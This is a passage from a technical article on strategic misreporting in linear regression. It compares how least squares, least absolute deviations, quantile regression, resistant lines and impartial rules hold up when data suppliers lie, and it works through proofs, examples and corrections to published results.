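The line fitted to honest reports misses the two middle suppliers by only 0.005, but in trying to remove that error they end up reporting 1 and 0. They are at almost the same place, and one wants the line higher while the other wants it lower, so their lies nearly cancel. When the second supplier raises their report and the third lowers theirs by the same amount, the second supplier's prediction moves by only 1% of that amount. Their lies change only the tilt of the line, which flattens and misses the two outer suppliers by 0.054. The outer suppliers already report 0 and 1, so they can't correct this error, and the result is the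 same whether they are honest or strategic.

The total squared error rises from 0.000059 to 0.0059. In general the ratio is $1 + 1/e^2$, which is 101 here, and it grows without limit as $e$ shrinks. But the errors themselves shrink too:

| $e$ | Ratio of squared errors | Largest error, all honest | Largest error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.005 | 0.054 |
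| 0.01 | 10,001 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

In this family of examples, the ratio of equilibrium error to honest error is highest where the lies do the least harm. It gets so large because the honest points are almost exactly on a line, so the honest error is close to zero. At $e = 0.01$, the equilibrium error is ten thousand times the honest error, but every prediction is within about 0.005 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1.

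The result is still informative because some rules avoid large ratios altogether. Huang and colleagues have a strategyproof rule whose squared error never exceeds $d+1$ times the honest OLS error, or three times for a straight line. In the four-point example, ordinary LAD returns the line through the two outer points, and its squared error is only 1% above the honest minimum when $e = 0.1$.

Hossain and Shah also prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded for any convex penalty, if the analyst gives it enough weight. We learn little about the effect of lying from this result, because the true points in their proof fall exactly on a model that the penalty rules out. Honest OLS therefore has no error, while the penalised rule has some whatever anyone reports. They leave open whether a small penalty could keep the price of anarchy bounded.

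The example with four suppliers also shows how slowly best replies can converge. Starting from honest reports at $e = 0.1$, the second supplier first adds 0.021 to their label. The third then subtracts 0.041, the second adds another 0.040, and every later move is about 4% smaller than the one before. The reports approach 1 and 0 but never reach them. Hossain and Shah show that with a plain average, there is always some order of moves that reaches equilibrium in a finite number of steps.

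### How much error in practice?

Hossain and Shah simulated the game to see what happens away from the worst case. In their standard set-up, 100 strategic suppliers each had six features ($d = 7$ with the intercept), and the learner used OLS. They drew the features and coefficients at random, added noise to the labels and rescaled the labels to between 0 and 1. The suppliers then took turns changing their reports until none wanted to change again, and this process always reached an equilibrium. For each setting, they averaged the ratio of equilibrium error to honest error over 1,000 datasets.

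The ratio fell quickly as the number of suppliers rose from 10 towards 3,000, although the suppliers needed more moves to settle. It rose with the number of features, as long as there were fewer coefficients than suppliers. With as many coefficients as suppliers, the model can pass through every point, so nobody has a reason to lie. The simulated data may make OLS look better than it is, because the features and noise are symmetric. About as many suppliers want to pull the fit up as down, so many of the lies cancel out.

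Hossain and Shah found that the squared error rose steadily with the power $p$ from 1.1 to 10, and that LAD did no worse than any of these rules. This surprised them, because they had expected a trade-off in which a smaller $p$ should leave less room for manipulation, but OLS minimises the squared error by which they judged the result. They got the same pattern when they measured the errors with powers other than 2.

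Fitting a constant suggests a reason. If $k$ of $n$ suppliers report 1 and the others report 0, the fitted constant $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \left(\frac{k}{n-k}\right)^{1/(p-1)} .$$

When 30 of 100 people report 1, the result is 0.0002 for $p = 1.1$, 0.3 for $p = 2$ and 0.48 for $p = 10$. When $p$ is close to 1, the fit nearly follows the majority, as a median does. When $p$ is large, the fit stays near the middle of the permitted range almost regardless of how many people want it higher.

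Hossain and Shah then varied the share of strategic suppliers from 10% to 100% in two real housing datasets. In the California data, with about 2,000 data points and nine features, the mean squared error rose by 27% when only 10% of the suppliers were strategic and doubled when all of them were. The typical error, measured by the square root of that figure, therefore rose by about 13% and 41%. The paper attributes these results to a plot of simulated data in which everyone is strategic and the number of features varies. This must be a slip for the California plot, which varies the share of strategic suppliers.

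The second dataset, on real estate valuation, had about 400 data points and seven features. Strategic reports did less damage there, and when few suppliers were strategic, OLS at equilibrium had a lower error than LAD. Some crossover is to be expected, although Hossain and Shah call this surprising. OLS has the smallest squared error by definition when no supplier is strategic, while LAD has the same error however many are. An analyst who believes that most suppliers are honest may therefore do better to keep OLS and accept some misreporting. In the simulations, where everyone was strategic by default, LAD did better.

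### What if suppliers know less?

Calculating an equilibrium seems to require each supplier to know the others' true labels and work out what everyone will do. Hossain and Shah call this an assumption that future work should drop.

Li, Wu and colleagues have since done so for averages. They first point out that suppliers who take turns need to see only the others' latest reports, not their true values. They then consider a single round in which nobody sees anything and each supplier knows only how the others' true values are distributed. The best report now depends on what the supplier expects the others to report on average. If the true values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all $n$ reports have equal weight, the equilibrium report is

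$$\tilde{y}_i = n\,y_i - \frac{n-1}{2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With ten suppliers, anyone whose true value is below 0.45 reports 0 and anyone above 0.55 reports 1, so on average nine out of ten go to an extreme. With 100 suppliers, 99% do. Not knowing the others' labels therefore doesn't make people any more honest.

These formulas assume that a supplier's loss is the squared distance from the truth. Under that assumption, the same reasoning applies to OLS with features, where a supplier again exaggerates by a factor of $1/H_{ii}$ until the report hits a limit.

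Real people may not reason this way. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on dividing a budget between public projects, in which participants behaved as predicted under averaging when the equilibrium strategies were easy to identify.

Suppliers can also affect the fit without lying. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (2021) analyses a game in which suppliers choose how precise their data will be. In this game, the price of anarchy has a finite bound for any given number of suppliers.

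### What if the limits change?

The limits on reports matter more than the information agents have. Without limits, OLS with an intercept generally has no pure equilibrium, because someone will always want to change their report unless everyone is satisfied with the fit. That can happen only if the true points all lie exactly on one linear model.

Any limits on the reports help determine the outcome. In the earlier example, three stores could sell 10, 12 and 20 jackets, and the forecast is the mean of their reports, which is 14 if all three managers are honest. Suppose instead that all three are strategic and that no report may be negative.

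| Highest permitted report | Equilibrium reports | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0, 6, 30 | 12 |
| 40 | 0, 0, 40 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 0, 0, 50 | 16.7 |
| 60 or more | 0, 0, 60 | 20 |

If the upper limit on requests is high, the manager who wants the highest forecast gets it, because the other two can't request less than 0 to offset the exaggeration. Lowering the limit brings the forecast down to what the middle store wants. So the analyst who sets the limit is choosing which store gets the forecast it wants, perhaps without realising it.

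Renault and Trannoy treat such a cap on votes as a tool, and show that it may be necessary when a minority has enough weight to push an average too far in its own direction. Their example is a tax system in which people choose how much of their tax goes to a particular use. Spain, for instance, let taxpayers direct at most 3% of their income tax to the Catholic Church.

In their experiments, Hossain and Shah rescaled the true labels to a range and used its ends as the limits. An analyst rarely knows the range of the true labels in advance and would probably have to allow a wider one, which leaves more room for exaggeration. A different range could therefore give quite different figures from the 27% and the doubling in the California data.

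## Why does minimising absolute errors make honest reporting safe?

Under least absolute deviations (LAD), the fitted line depends on which side of it each report lies, not on how far away the report is. Exaggerating in the direction the supplier wants therefore does not change the line. A supplier can move it only by reporting a value on the other side, and that moves the prediction away from their true label.

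When the analyst fits one number for everybody, LAD returns the median. If the forecast rises slightly, its distance from each report below it grows by the amount of the rise, and its distance from each report above it shrinks by the same amount. These changes balance at the median because as many reports lie above it as below. This is why the third manager in the three-store example couldn't raise the forecast by exaggerating.

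### From the median to a line

A line can tilt as well as rise and fall, so LAD has to balance both the number of people above and below the line and the sums of their incomes. In the eight-person tax example that Perote and colleagues gave their participants, the LAD line is $\hat{y} = 3.12 + 0.642x$, which passes through the points at incomes 2 and 14. The people at incomes 6, 10 and 12 are above it, and those at 4, 8 and 16 are below. Because there are three people on each side, a small rise in the line leaves the total distance from these six unchanged. The incomes on each side also add up to 28, so a small tilt leaves it unchanged too. But any such change moves the line off at least one of the two points it passes through, which increases the sum of absolute errors, and no other line has a sum as small.

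In general, $\beta$ minimises the sum of absolute errors when there are numbers $s_i$ with

$$\sum_i s_i x_i = 0,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a report above the line, $-1$ for a report below it, and anything from $-1$ to 1 for a report on it. The size of a residual doesn't appear in this condition. A report above the line can therefore go up as far as the supplier likes without changing the fit, a property that Narula and Wellington observed in 1985, as Chen and colleagues note.

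The person at income 16 has a true label of 10 and a LAD prediction of 13.4, so they would like the line to be lower. This is what different reports would do under the two rules:

| Report at income 16 | LAD slope | LAD prediction at 16 | OLS prediction at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| 2.3 | 0.64 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 (the truth) | 0.64 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
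| 20 | 1.11 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| 24 | 1.14 | 20.4 | 20.1 |

The report of 2.3, which helped this person so much under OLS, changes nothing under LAD. A report of 20 moves the line, but it raises the prediction to 20, twice the true value. The LAD prediction equals the report when the report is between 13.4 and 20.4, and otherwise stays at the nearer limit. Since the true value is below 13.4, the closest prediction this person can get is 13.4, which an honest report produces. Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst can find such limits by entering an extremely low report and then an extremely high one.

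LAD loses little accuracy here. Its total squared error on the true labels is 95.4, compared with 91.1 for OLS with honest reports and 115.8 for OLS after the report of 2.3.

### The proof

The argument so far covers one supplier and a straight line, but Dekel and colleagues prove that LAD is group strategyproof for any convex class of functions, as long as each supplier holds one point. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Examples include straight lines, polynomials up to a given degree, and functions that never decrease.

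LAD first finds the functions with the smallest sum of absolute errors. If several tie, it picks the one with the smallest $T(f)$, where $T$ is a strictly convex function that the analyst chose beforehand, such as the sum of the squared coefficients.

Suppose a coalition lies. Let $R(f)$ be the sum of absolute errors when its members report the truth, and $\tilde{R}(f)$ the sum when they lie. The other suppliers' reports are the same in both cases, and may be false. Let $\hat{f}$ be the fit when the coalition is honest and $\tilde{f}$ the fit when it lies. The proof shows that if the lies leave no member worse off, then $\tilde{f}$ and $\hat{f}$ must be the same function.

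1. Replace each member's false report with the prediction that member ended up with, $\tilde{f}(x_i)$. This reduces the error of $\tilde{f}$ at that point by the whole distance the report moves, and no other function's error can fall by more. So $\tilde{f}$ is still the fit, and we can assume that the false reports were $\tilde{f}(x_i)$ all along.

2. Take a short step from the honest fit towards the dishonest one, to $f_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat{f} + \alpha\tilde{f}$, with $\alpha$ so small that no member's prediction crosses their true label. Convexity guarantees that $f_\alpha$ is in the class. Since no member is worse off, $\tilde{f}(x_i)$ is either between the true label and $\hat{f}(x_i)$, or on the far side of the true label. In both cases, the true label and the false report lie on the same side of $\hat{f}(x_i)$ and of $f_\alpha(x_i)$. Swapping one for the other therefore changes the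 errors of $\hat{f}$ and $f_\alpha$ by the same amount. Adding up over the coalition, there is a single number $C$ with
$$\tilde{R}(\hat{f}) = R(\hat{f}) + C, \qquad \tilde{R}(f_\alpha) = R(f_\alpha) + C .$$

3. The honest fit minimises $R$, so $R(\hat{f}) \le R(f_\alpha)$, and adding $C$ to both sides gives $\tilde{R}(\hat{f}) \le \tilde{R}(f_\alpha)$. Sums of absolute errors are convex, so
$$\tilde{R}(f_\alpha) \le (1-\alpha)\tilde{R}(\hat{f}) + \alpha\tilde{R}(\tilde{f}) .$$
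Together these give $\tilde{R}(\hat{f}) \le \tilde{R}(\tilde{f})$. But $\tilde{f}$ minimises $\tilde{R}$, so the two must be equal. The lies can have changed the fit only if $\hat{f}$ and $\tilde{f}$ tie.

4. If they tie, $f_\alpha$ also minimises $\tilde{R}$, and subtracting $C$ shows that it minimises $R$ as well. With honest reports the rule chose $\hat{f}$ over $f_\alpha$, so $T(\hat{f}) \le T(f_\alpha)$. With false reports it chose $\tilde{f}$ over $\hat{f}$, so $T(\tilde{f}) \le T(\hat{f})$. If the two fits were different, strict convexity would give
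$$T(f_\alpha) < (1-\alpha)T(\hat{f}) + \alpha T(\tilde{f}) \le T(\hat{f}),$$
which is a contradiction. So $\tilde{f} = \hat{f}$.

Therefore, whenever a coalition's lies change the fit, at least one of the liars gets a strictly worse prediction. A supplier who lies alone either changes no one's prediction or makes their own worse. This rules out the kind of favour described earlier, where two suppliers report each other's true labels without making their own predictions worse.

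The proof uses only which side of the truth each prediction is on and, when two are on the same side, which is closer. It never compares a prediction that is too high with one that is too low, so it covers all single-peaked preferences, including asymmetric ones.

Withholding data doesn't help a supplier either. It gives the same fit as reporting the value that the line fitted to the others' data predicts for that supplier, and that report can't give the supplier a better result than reporting the truth.

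Convexity is essential because step 2 relies on functions close to the honest fit. Suppose a warehouse ships only full boxes of ten, so the common forecast for two stores has to be 0 or 10 jackets. The stores could sell 4 and 7. The errors add up to 11 for a forecast of 0 and to 9 for a forecast of 10, so LAD chooses 10. The first manager would rather have 0 and can get it by reporting 0, which changes the totals to 7 and 13. Exaggeration works here because the only two options are far apart. The same problem can arise when an analyst limits a model to, say, three of twenty features, because an average of two such models may use six.

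### Why ties need a rule

If two stores could sell 10 and 20 jackets, every forecast from 10 to 20 has the same total absolute error. The textbook median is the midpoint, 15, which for two reports is also the mean, so the second manager can raise it to 20 by reporting 30. Chen and colleagues therefore define the median of an even number of reports as either the lower or the higher of the two middle ones, and the analyst must choose which in advance.

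The function $T$ likewise breaks ties for any convex class. With $T(a) = a^2$, the rule picks the tied forecast closest to zero, which is 10 whether the second manager reports 20 or 30. The analyst could instead pick the tied forecast closest to 14, or to any other number that doesn't depend on the reports.

Breaking ties takes an extra calculation. Dekel and colleagues formulate minimising the total error as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the tie-break as a second problem that minimises the squared coefficients among the tied solutions. An analyst who runs only the linear program gets whichever tied solution the software finds first, and the proof doesn't cover that choice. The eight-person data have a single best line, so the tie-break makes no difference there.

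### Where the proof fails for squared errors

Step 2 fails for OLS. If a report changes from $y$ to $\tilde{y}$, the squared error of a prediction $a$ changes by

$$(\tilde{y}-a)^2 - (y-a)^2 = (\tilde{y}-y)(\tilde{y}+y-2a),$$

which depends on $a$. When the person at income 16 reports 2.3 instead of 10, the squared error of a line that predicts 14.3 there rises by about 125, while that of a line that predicts 13.3 rises by only about 110. The lie favours the lower line. Under LAD, both errors would rise by 7.7, and the lie would favour neither.

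Dekel and colleagues show that the problem extends to any convex class of functions and any loss that is strictly convex in the size of the error and gets steeper without limit. With such a loss, if the prediction misses a supplier's true label and some function in the class would predict that label correctly, the supplier can gain from some false report.

A loss function that limits the influence of outliers can still be open to manipulation. The Huber loss, a common choice in robust statistics, squares errors up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its slope is bounded. But with a threshold of 15, the forecast for the two stores in the example above is still the mean of their reports, so the second manager can raise it from 15 to 20 by reporting 30.

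### Weights and penalties

Chen and colleagues extend the result to rules that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,|\tilde{y}_i - f(x_i)| + h(f),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and $h$ is a convex penalty. The proof needs few changes. In step 2, the weights multiply each supplier's contribution to $C$, but the total is still the same for $\hat{f}$ and $f_\alpha$. The penalty depends on the function and not on the reports, so it cancels out there, and because it is convex, step 3 still works.

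An analyst can therefore give large stores more weight than small ones, or add a ridge penalty to keep the coefficients small, without giving anyone a reason to lie. With OLS, a ridge penalty leaves the incentive to lie in place, as the earlier sections showed. A strictly convex penalty also removes ties.

A penalty can act like extra reports that nobody controls. Adding $|a - 15|$ to the sum for a common forecast $a$ has the same effect as adding another store that always reports 15. Hossain and Shah derived a strategyproof version of averaging that takes the median of the true labels and some fixed numbers, and it is equivalent to LAD with a penalty of this kind.

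The weights may depend on the features but not on the reports. For example, the OLS line minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors in which each supplier's weight is the size of their own OLS residual. These weights depend on the reports, so suppliers can again gain by exaggerating. The penalty, too, may depend on the features but not on the reports. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the common practice of trying several penalty strengths and keeping the one that best predicts the reported labels.

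Huang and colleagues use the square root of each supplier's leverage as the weight, which gives their rule its accuracy guarantee. In the eight-person example, these weights do not change the LAD line.

### Quantile regression

Some analysts would rather err in one direction. A retailer that wants to avoid empty shelves, for example, may want forecasts that are too high more often than too low. Quantile regression allows this by multiplying the absolute error by $q$ when a report exceeds the prediction and by $1-q$ when it falls short. LAD is the case $q = 0.5$, apart from a constant factor.

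Chen and colleagues state that quantile regression is not strategyproof, but their counterexample, which has 20 data points and $q = 0.4$, doesn't work. In it, a supplier at $x = 13.9$ with a true label of 7.4 is supposed to gain by reporting 2,000. The line fitted to the true labels passes through (23.0, 6.6) and (71.2, 33.2), so it predicts about 1.6 at $x = 13.9$. The supplier's true label is already above the line, so reporting 2,000 would not move the line. In another version of the paper, they label the lines in the plot with the name of a different rule, which may be where the mistake came from.

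In fact, their own theorem shows that there can be no such counterexample. For a residual $r$, the quantile loss equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|r| + \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) r .$$

Summed over all suppliers, the second term is $(q-\tfrac12)\sum_i \tilde{y}_i - (q-\tfrac12)\sum_i f(x_i)$. The first part is the same for every function, so it can't affect the fit. The second part doesn't depend on the reports, and it is linear in $f$ and therefore convex. Quantile regression is thus LAD with a convex penalty, and with a fixed tie-break it is group strategyproof for every $q$ between 0 and 1. The retailer can therefore choose a high quantile without giving its managers a reason to lie. This also answers a question that Chen and colleagues leave open, which is how to find a strategyproof version of quantiles for linear regression.

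### What the guarantee assumes

The assumptions fit some situations well. Dekel and colleagues describe a system that learns the capacities of service providers, such as internet routers, and uses them to divide work among the providers. A provider wants its allocation to match its capacity, since more work brings more revenue but too much would overload it. If each provider reports one capacity and cares only about its own allocation, it has no reason to lie under LAD.

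The guarantee doesn't cover suppliers who control several points and trade off the accuracy of one prediction against another. It also requires people to report their features honestly. If the person with income 16 could claim an income of about 10.7 while still reporting a label of 10, LAD would predict exactly 10 for them.

The guarantee also does not cover suppliers who care about other people's predictions. When the person at income 16 reports 20, the prediction for the person at 14 goes from exactly right to 5.7 too high. A supplier who wanted to harm a rival might accept a worse prediction of their own to do so.

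Others may care about the coefficients. For example, the eight points could come from clinics testing a drug, with the dose as the feature and the patients' improvement as the label. The slope then measures how well the drug works. The manufacturer runs the clinic with the highest dose, 16, and doesn't care what the line predicts there. If it reports an improvement of 20 instead of 10, the LAD slope rises from 0.64 to 1.11, and the drug looks almost three-quarters more effective. The same lie would raise the OLS slope slightly less, from 0.66 to 1.08. But no report from this clinic can push the LAD slope above 1.14, while a higher report would always raise the OLS slope further.

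## Which other regression rules are strategyproof?

When an analyst fits a single number, LAD with a suitable penalty can reproduce every strategyproof rule that treats suppliers alike. For lines, there are other families of strategyproof rules, some of which predate the idea of a strategic supplier, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Medians with phantoms

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied votes in which each person names their favourite point on a line. Fitting a constant is such a vote. In a generalised median, the analyst adds $n+1$ fixed numbers, called phantoms, to the $n$ reports and takes the median of all $2n+1$. The phantoms can be infinite. As Chen and colleagues recount, Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule that treats suppliers alike is a generalised median.

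Three stores that could sell 10, 12 and 20 jackets need four phantoms:

| Phantoms | Forecast | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| −∞, −∞, ∞, ∞ | 12 | Returns the ordinary median |
| −∞, −∞, −∞, ∞ | 10 | Returns the lowest report |
| −∞, ∞, ∞, ∞ | 20 | Returns the highest report |
| −∞, 15, 15, ∞ | 15 | Stays at 15 unless all three reports are on the same side of it |
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | Ignores the reports |

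No manager can gain by lying under any of these rules, for the same reason as with the ordinary median.

If $k$ managers report extremely high numbers and the others report extremely low ones, the forecast is the $(k+1)$th smallest phantom. The analyst's choice of phantoms therefore determines how high a forecast one manager can get alone, how high two can get together, and so on. If at least one phantom is at $-\infty$ and at least one is at $+\infty$, the forecast always lies between the lowest and highest reports. The fixed numbers $1/n, 2/n, \dots$ in Hossain and Shah's strategyproof version of averaging are also phantoms.

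Penalised LAD includes all the generalised medians, because a finite phantom adds a penalty like the earlier $|a-15|$ and infinite phantoms add a penalty proportional to $a$.

### The resistant line

John Tukey, who named the hat matrix, also popularised a way of fitting a line with medians. The analyst sorts the points by their feature, takes a left group $L$ and a right group $R$, and picks the line that makes the median residual zero in both:

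$$\operatorname*{med}_{i\in L}\,(\tilde{y}_i - \beta_1 x_i - \beta_0) \;=\; \operatorname*{med}_{j\in R}\,(\tilde{y}_j - \beta_1 x_j - \beta_0) \;=\; 0 .$$

Tukey's method uses the outer thirds of the data and ignores the middle third. Brown and Mood's older method, from 1951, uses the two halves.

Perote and colleagues taught participants to find this line by comparing slopes. In the eight-person tax example, the left group has incomes 2, 4 and 6, and the right group has incomes 12, 14 and 16. For each person on the left, the method calculates the slopes of the lines to each person on the right and takes their median.

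| From income | Slope to 12 | Slope to 14 | Slope to 16 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

The median of the three medians is 0.64, the slope of the line through the points with incomes 2 and 14. This is also the LAD line, $\hat{y} = 3.12 + 0.642x$. The intercept formula that Perote and colleagues print would give 13.4 instead of 3.12, because it pairs each income with the wrong label. The residuals are −3.4, 0 and 3.8 on the left and 5.0, 0 and −3.4 on the right, so both medians are zero.

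For the person at income 16, any report below 13.4 leaves the right-hand median unchanged, and a higher report can only raise the line. The limits on this person's prediction are 13.4 and 20.4, the same as under LAD.

The two rules can differ, however. If the person at income 10 reports 0 instead of 15, the LAD slope falls to 0.40 and that person's prediction falls from 9.5 to 7.6, further from the truth. The resistant line does not change because it does not depend on the reports from the people at incomes 8 and 10. They therefore have no reason to lie, but their honest reports cannot improve the fit either.

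An analyst who has collected honest reports this way may be tempted to run OLS on them. In their slides for *Strategy-proof estimators for simple regression*, Perote and Perote-Peña warn that the analyst must commit to using the strategyproof line when allocating resources. If suppliers expect a switch to OLS, they have the same incentives to misreport as they would under OLS. Perote and Perote-Peña also point out that these rules assume suppliers care about their true values. Someone who only wants their reported figure to look normal can achieve that by reporting whatever they expect the line to predict.

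### A family of rules and a mistaken proof

In the paper behind those slides, Perote and Perote-Peña (2004) placed the resistant line in a larger family of rules, which they called clockwise repeated medians. The analyst uses the features to choose two sets of suppliers, $S$ and $S'$. For each point in $S$, the analyst measures the direction to every point in $S'$ as an angle from the vertical and takes the median angle. The median of those medians picks out one point in $S$ and one in $S'$, and the fitted line passes through both.

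The rule uses angles because a point in $S$ may have members of $S'$ on both sides, and a slope alone doesn't distinguish left from right. If all of $S$ lies to the left of $S'$, ranking by angle is the same as ranking by slope, and the rule is a resistant line.

Perote and Perote-Peña claimed that the rule is strategyproof whenever $S'$ contains all of $S$ or the two sets have no members in common. In 2018 Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the long geometric proof, and gave counterexamples. In one of them, the sets have no common members:

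$$S = \{(1, 0),\ (3, 1),\ (5, 1.9)\}, \qquad S' = \{(0, 1),\ (2, 2),\ (4, 3)\}.$$

With honest reports, the median angles pick out $(3,1)$ and $(0,1)$, so the fit is the flat line $y = 1$. The supplier at $x = 4$ has a true label of 3 and gets a prediction of 1. If this supplier reports 1.8, the rule picks $(5, 1.9)$ and $(4, 1.8)$ instead. The new line is $y = 0.1x + 1.4$, and the supplier's prediction rises to 1.8.

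The supplier can raise the prediction by reporting a lower number because members of $S$ lie on both sides of $x = 4$. Lowering the report from 3 to 1.8 reduces the slope of the line through $(3,1)$ but increases the slope of the line through $(5, 1.9)$ from −1.1 to 0.1. This increase makes the angle from $(5,1.9)$ the median.

The slides also give a formula for the intercept, the median of $\tilde{y}_i - \beta_1 x_i$ over $S$, which doesn't always produce the line through the two chosen points. In this example, the formula gives a prediction of 1.1 after the lie, still an improvement on 1. The difference matters more in Chen and colleagues' other counterexample, where $S'$ contains $S$ and a supplier with a true label of 11 reports 0. If the line passes through the two points, the lie helps the supplier by raising the prediction from 9.5 to 9.8, but under the formula it hurts the supplier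 by lowering the prediction from 10 to 9.8.

Chen and colleagues state that the rule is group strategyproof if $S$ and $S'$ are the same set, if a vertical line separates them, or if they share no members and one of them has only one supplier. Each of the established estimators that Perote and Perote-Peña listed as members of the family meets one of these conditions, so the error affected the general claim more than the rules people were likely to use.

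Some of the surviving rules fit badly. Suppose the number of suppliers is even and $S$ and $S'$ both contain all of them. Chen and colleagues' proof then implies that every point in the left half of the data lies on the line or on one side of it, and every point in the right half lies on the line or on the other side. The eight-person example has two middle angles to choose from. The higher one gives a slope of −0.08 and the lower one gives 4.25, compared with 0.64 for the resistant line.

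### Choosing ranks instead of medians

The resistant line is still strategyproof if it uses residuals of other ranks instead of the median. Chen and colleagues define a generalised resistant line by choosing two groups of points, separated by a vertical line, and a rank for each group. The fit makes the residual of the chosen rank zero in each group. All the clockwise rules that meet the corrected conditions are generalised resistant lines.

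With two groups of three, each of the nine pairs of ranks gives one of the nine slopes in the table above. For example, an analyst who would rather predict too much than too little could make the highest residual zero in both groups. In the tax example, this gives the line through the reports at incomes 6 and 12, which has a slope of 0.83 and has none of the six outer reports above it. As with LAD weights, the analyst must choose the groups and ranks without looking at the reported labels.

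A model with $d$ coefficients needs $d$ groups, one for each residual that the fit sets to zero. The ham sandwich theorem guarantees that one straight cut can halve any $d$ sets in $d$ dimensions, such as two slices of bread and the ham between them in three dimensions. A data point with $d-1$ features and a label has $d$ dimensions, so there is always a fit that makes the median residual zero in all $d$ groups. There may be several such fits, and for ranks other than the median there may be none.

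The line may not be unique when the two groups overlap. For example, if one group consists of $(2,1)$, $(4,2)$ and $(8,11)$ and the other of $(1,0)$, $(5,2)$ and $(9,11)$, the lines $y = 2$ and $y = x - 1$ each make the median residual zero in both groups.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the groups to be separable by their features. For every way of dividing the groups into two sets, a flat boundary in the space of features must strictly separate one set from the other. With two features, each store is a point on a plane, and a straight line must be able to separate each of the three groups from the other two. Chen and colleagues' overview illustrates that this is impossible if one group lies between the others. Equivalently, no straight line can pass through all three groups, counting the space between a group's members as part of the group. Rules with separable groups and a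 fixed rank in each are called generalised resistant hyperplanes.

### Why these rules are group strategyproof

The proof depends on what Chen and colleagues call the hyperplane comparison lemma: for any two different fits, one of them gives a higher prediction than the other for every member of at least one group.

With one feature, two different lines cross at most once, and the line that is higher to the left of the crossing is lower to the right. The crossing can't fall inside both groups, because they don't overlap, so at least one group is entirely on one side of it. With two features, the fits are planes, which agree along a straight line in the space of features. Separability means that this line misses at least one group. The same argument works in higher dimensions.

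The lemma implies that two different fits can't satisfy the same ranks. In the group where the second fit is higher at every point, every residual is lower than under the first fit, so the $k$th smallest residual can't be zero under both.

A suitable fit always exists, which can be shown by counting. Each choice of one supplier from each group determines a fit through their points, and there are as many such choices as there are combinations of ranks. A fit that passes through exactly one point in each group satisfies exactly one combination. If it passes through two points in some group, it comes from two choices of suppliers and also satisfies two combinations, so the totals still match. No combination can have more than one fit, so each has exactly one.

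Suppose a coalition lies and changes the fit. By the lemma, the predictions in some group all move in the same direction, say upwards. Let $k$ be the rank for that group.

1. Under the old fit, the $k$th smallest residual was zero, so at least $k$ members of the group had labels at or below their predictions.
2. If none of them belongs to the coalition, their reports are the same as before, and because the predictions have risen, all their residuals are now negative. The $k$th smallest residual is then negative too, but the rule requires it to be zero.
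3. So at least one of them is in the coalition. This person's true label was already at or below the old prediction, and the new prediction is higher still. They are worse off.

If the predictions in the group move down, the same argument applies in reverse, so some member of the coalition loses in either case. This proof covers any number of features and rules out collusion, yet it is much shorter than the mistaken 2004 proof, which addressed only individual suppliers and a single feature.

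### How large can the groups be?

Suppliers outside the groups have no effect on the fit, so an analyst would want the groups to include as many suppliers as possible. With one feature, the analyst can split the data in half. Chen and colleagues didn't know in 2018 whether, with two or more features, there are always separable groups that each contain some fixed share of the suppliers.

If we take the question literally, the answer is no. Suppose there are two features and all the stores but one lie on a straight line in the plane. If three groups each have at least two stores, each group has a store on that line, so the line passes through all three and they aren't separable.

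If no three stores lie on a line, the ham sandwich theorem gives a more encouraging result. Suppose we divide the suppliers into three equal groups, A, B and C, in any way. Some line halves both A and B, and at least half of C is on one side of it. We keep the members of B and C on that side and the members of A on the other, so the line separates A from B and C. Repeating this to separate B and then C leaves about an eighth of each original group, so each remaining group contains about 1/24 of all suppliers.

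The guarantee shrinks quickly as features are added. With three features, there are four groups and seven ways to divide them into two camps, so the same argument guarantees only about 1/512 of the suppliers in each group. Many datasets will allow much larger groups, but it is unclear how large they can be in general. A line fitted to a small part of the data also may not be very accurate.

### Rules that ignore your report when predicting for you

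A rule is impartial if a supplier's report never affects their own prediction. Such a rule is strategyproof, but it may be open to collusion. Under the earlier rule that gives each of two suppliers the other's report as a prediction, neither can gain by lying alone, but both gain if they agree to swap reports.

With more suppliers, it is less clear that such rules exist, because two predictions already determine a line and everyone else's prediction with it. Chen and colleagues found a large family of them. For a single feature, the coefficients are

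$$\beta_1 = \sum_i g_i(\tilde{y}_i), \qquad \beta_0 = c - \sum_i g_i(\tilde{y}_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $c$ is a constant and each $g_i$ is any function the analyst likes. The prediction for supplier $i$ is then

$$\hat{y}_i = c + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j(\tilde{y}_j)\,(x_i - x_j),$$

which doesn't contain $\tilde{y}_i$. Each supplier's report turns the line around their own point, so it changes other people's predictions but not their own. If everyone has a different feature value, these are all the impartial rules for a line.

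The only impartial rules that are also group strategyproof are those that always return the same line. Under any other impartial rule, suppliers can collude, because one supplier's report can turn the line and move another's prediction closer to the truth without making the first supplier's own prediction worse. This problem does not arise when fitting a constant, where Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof.

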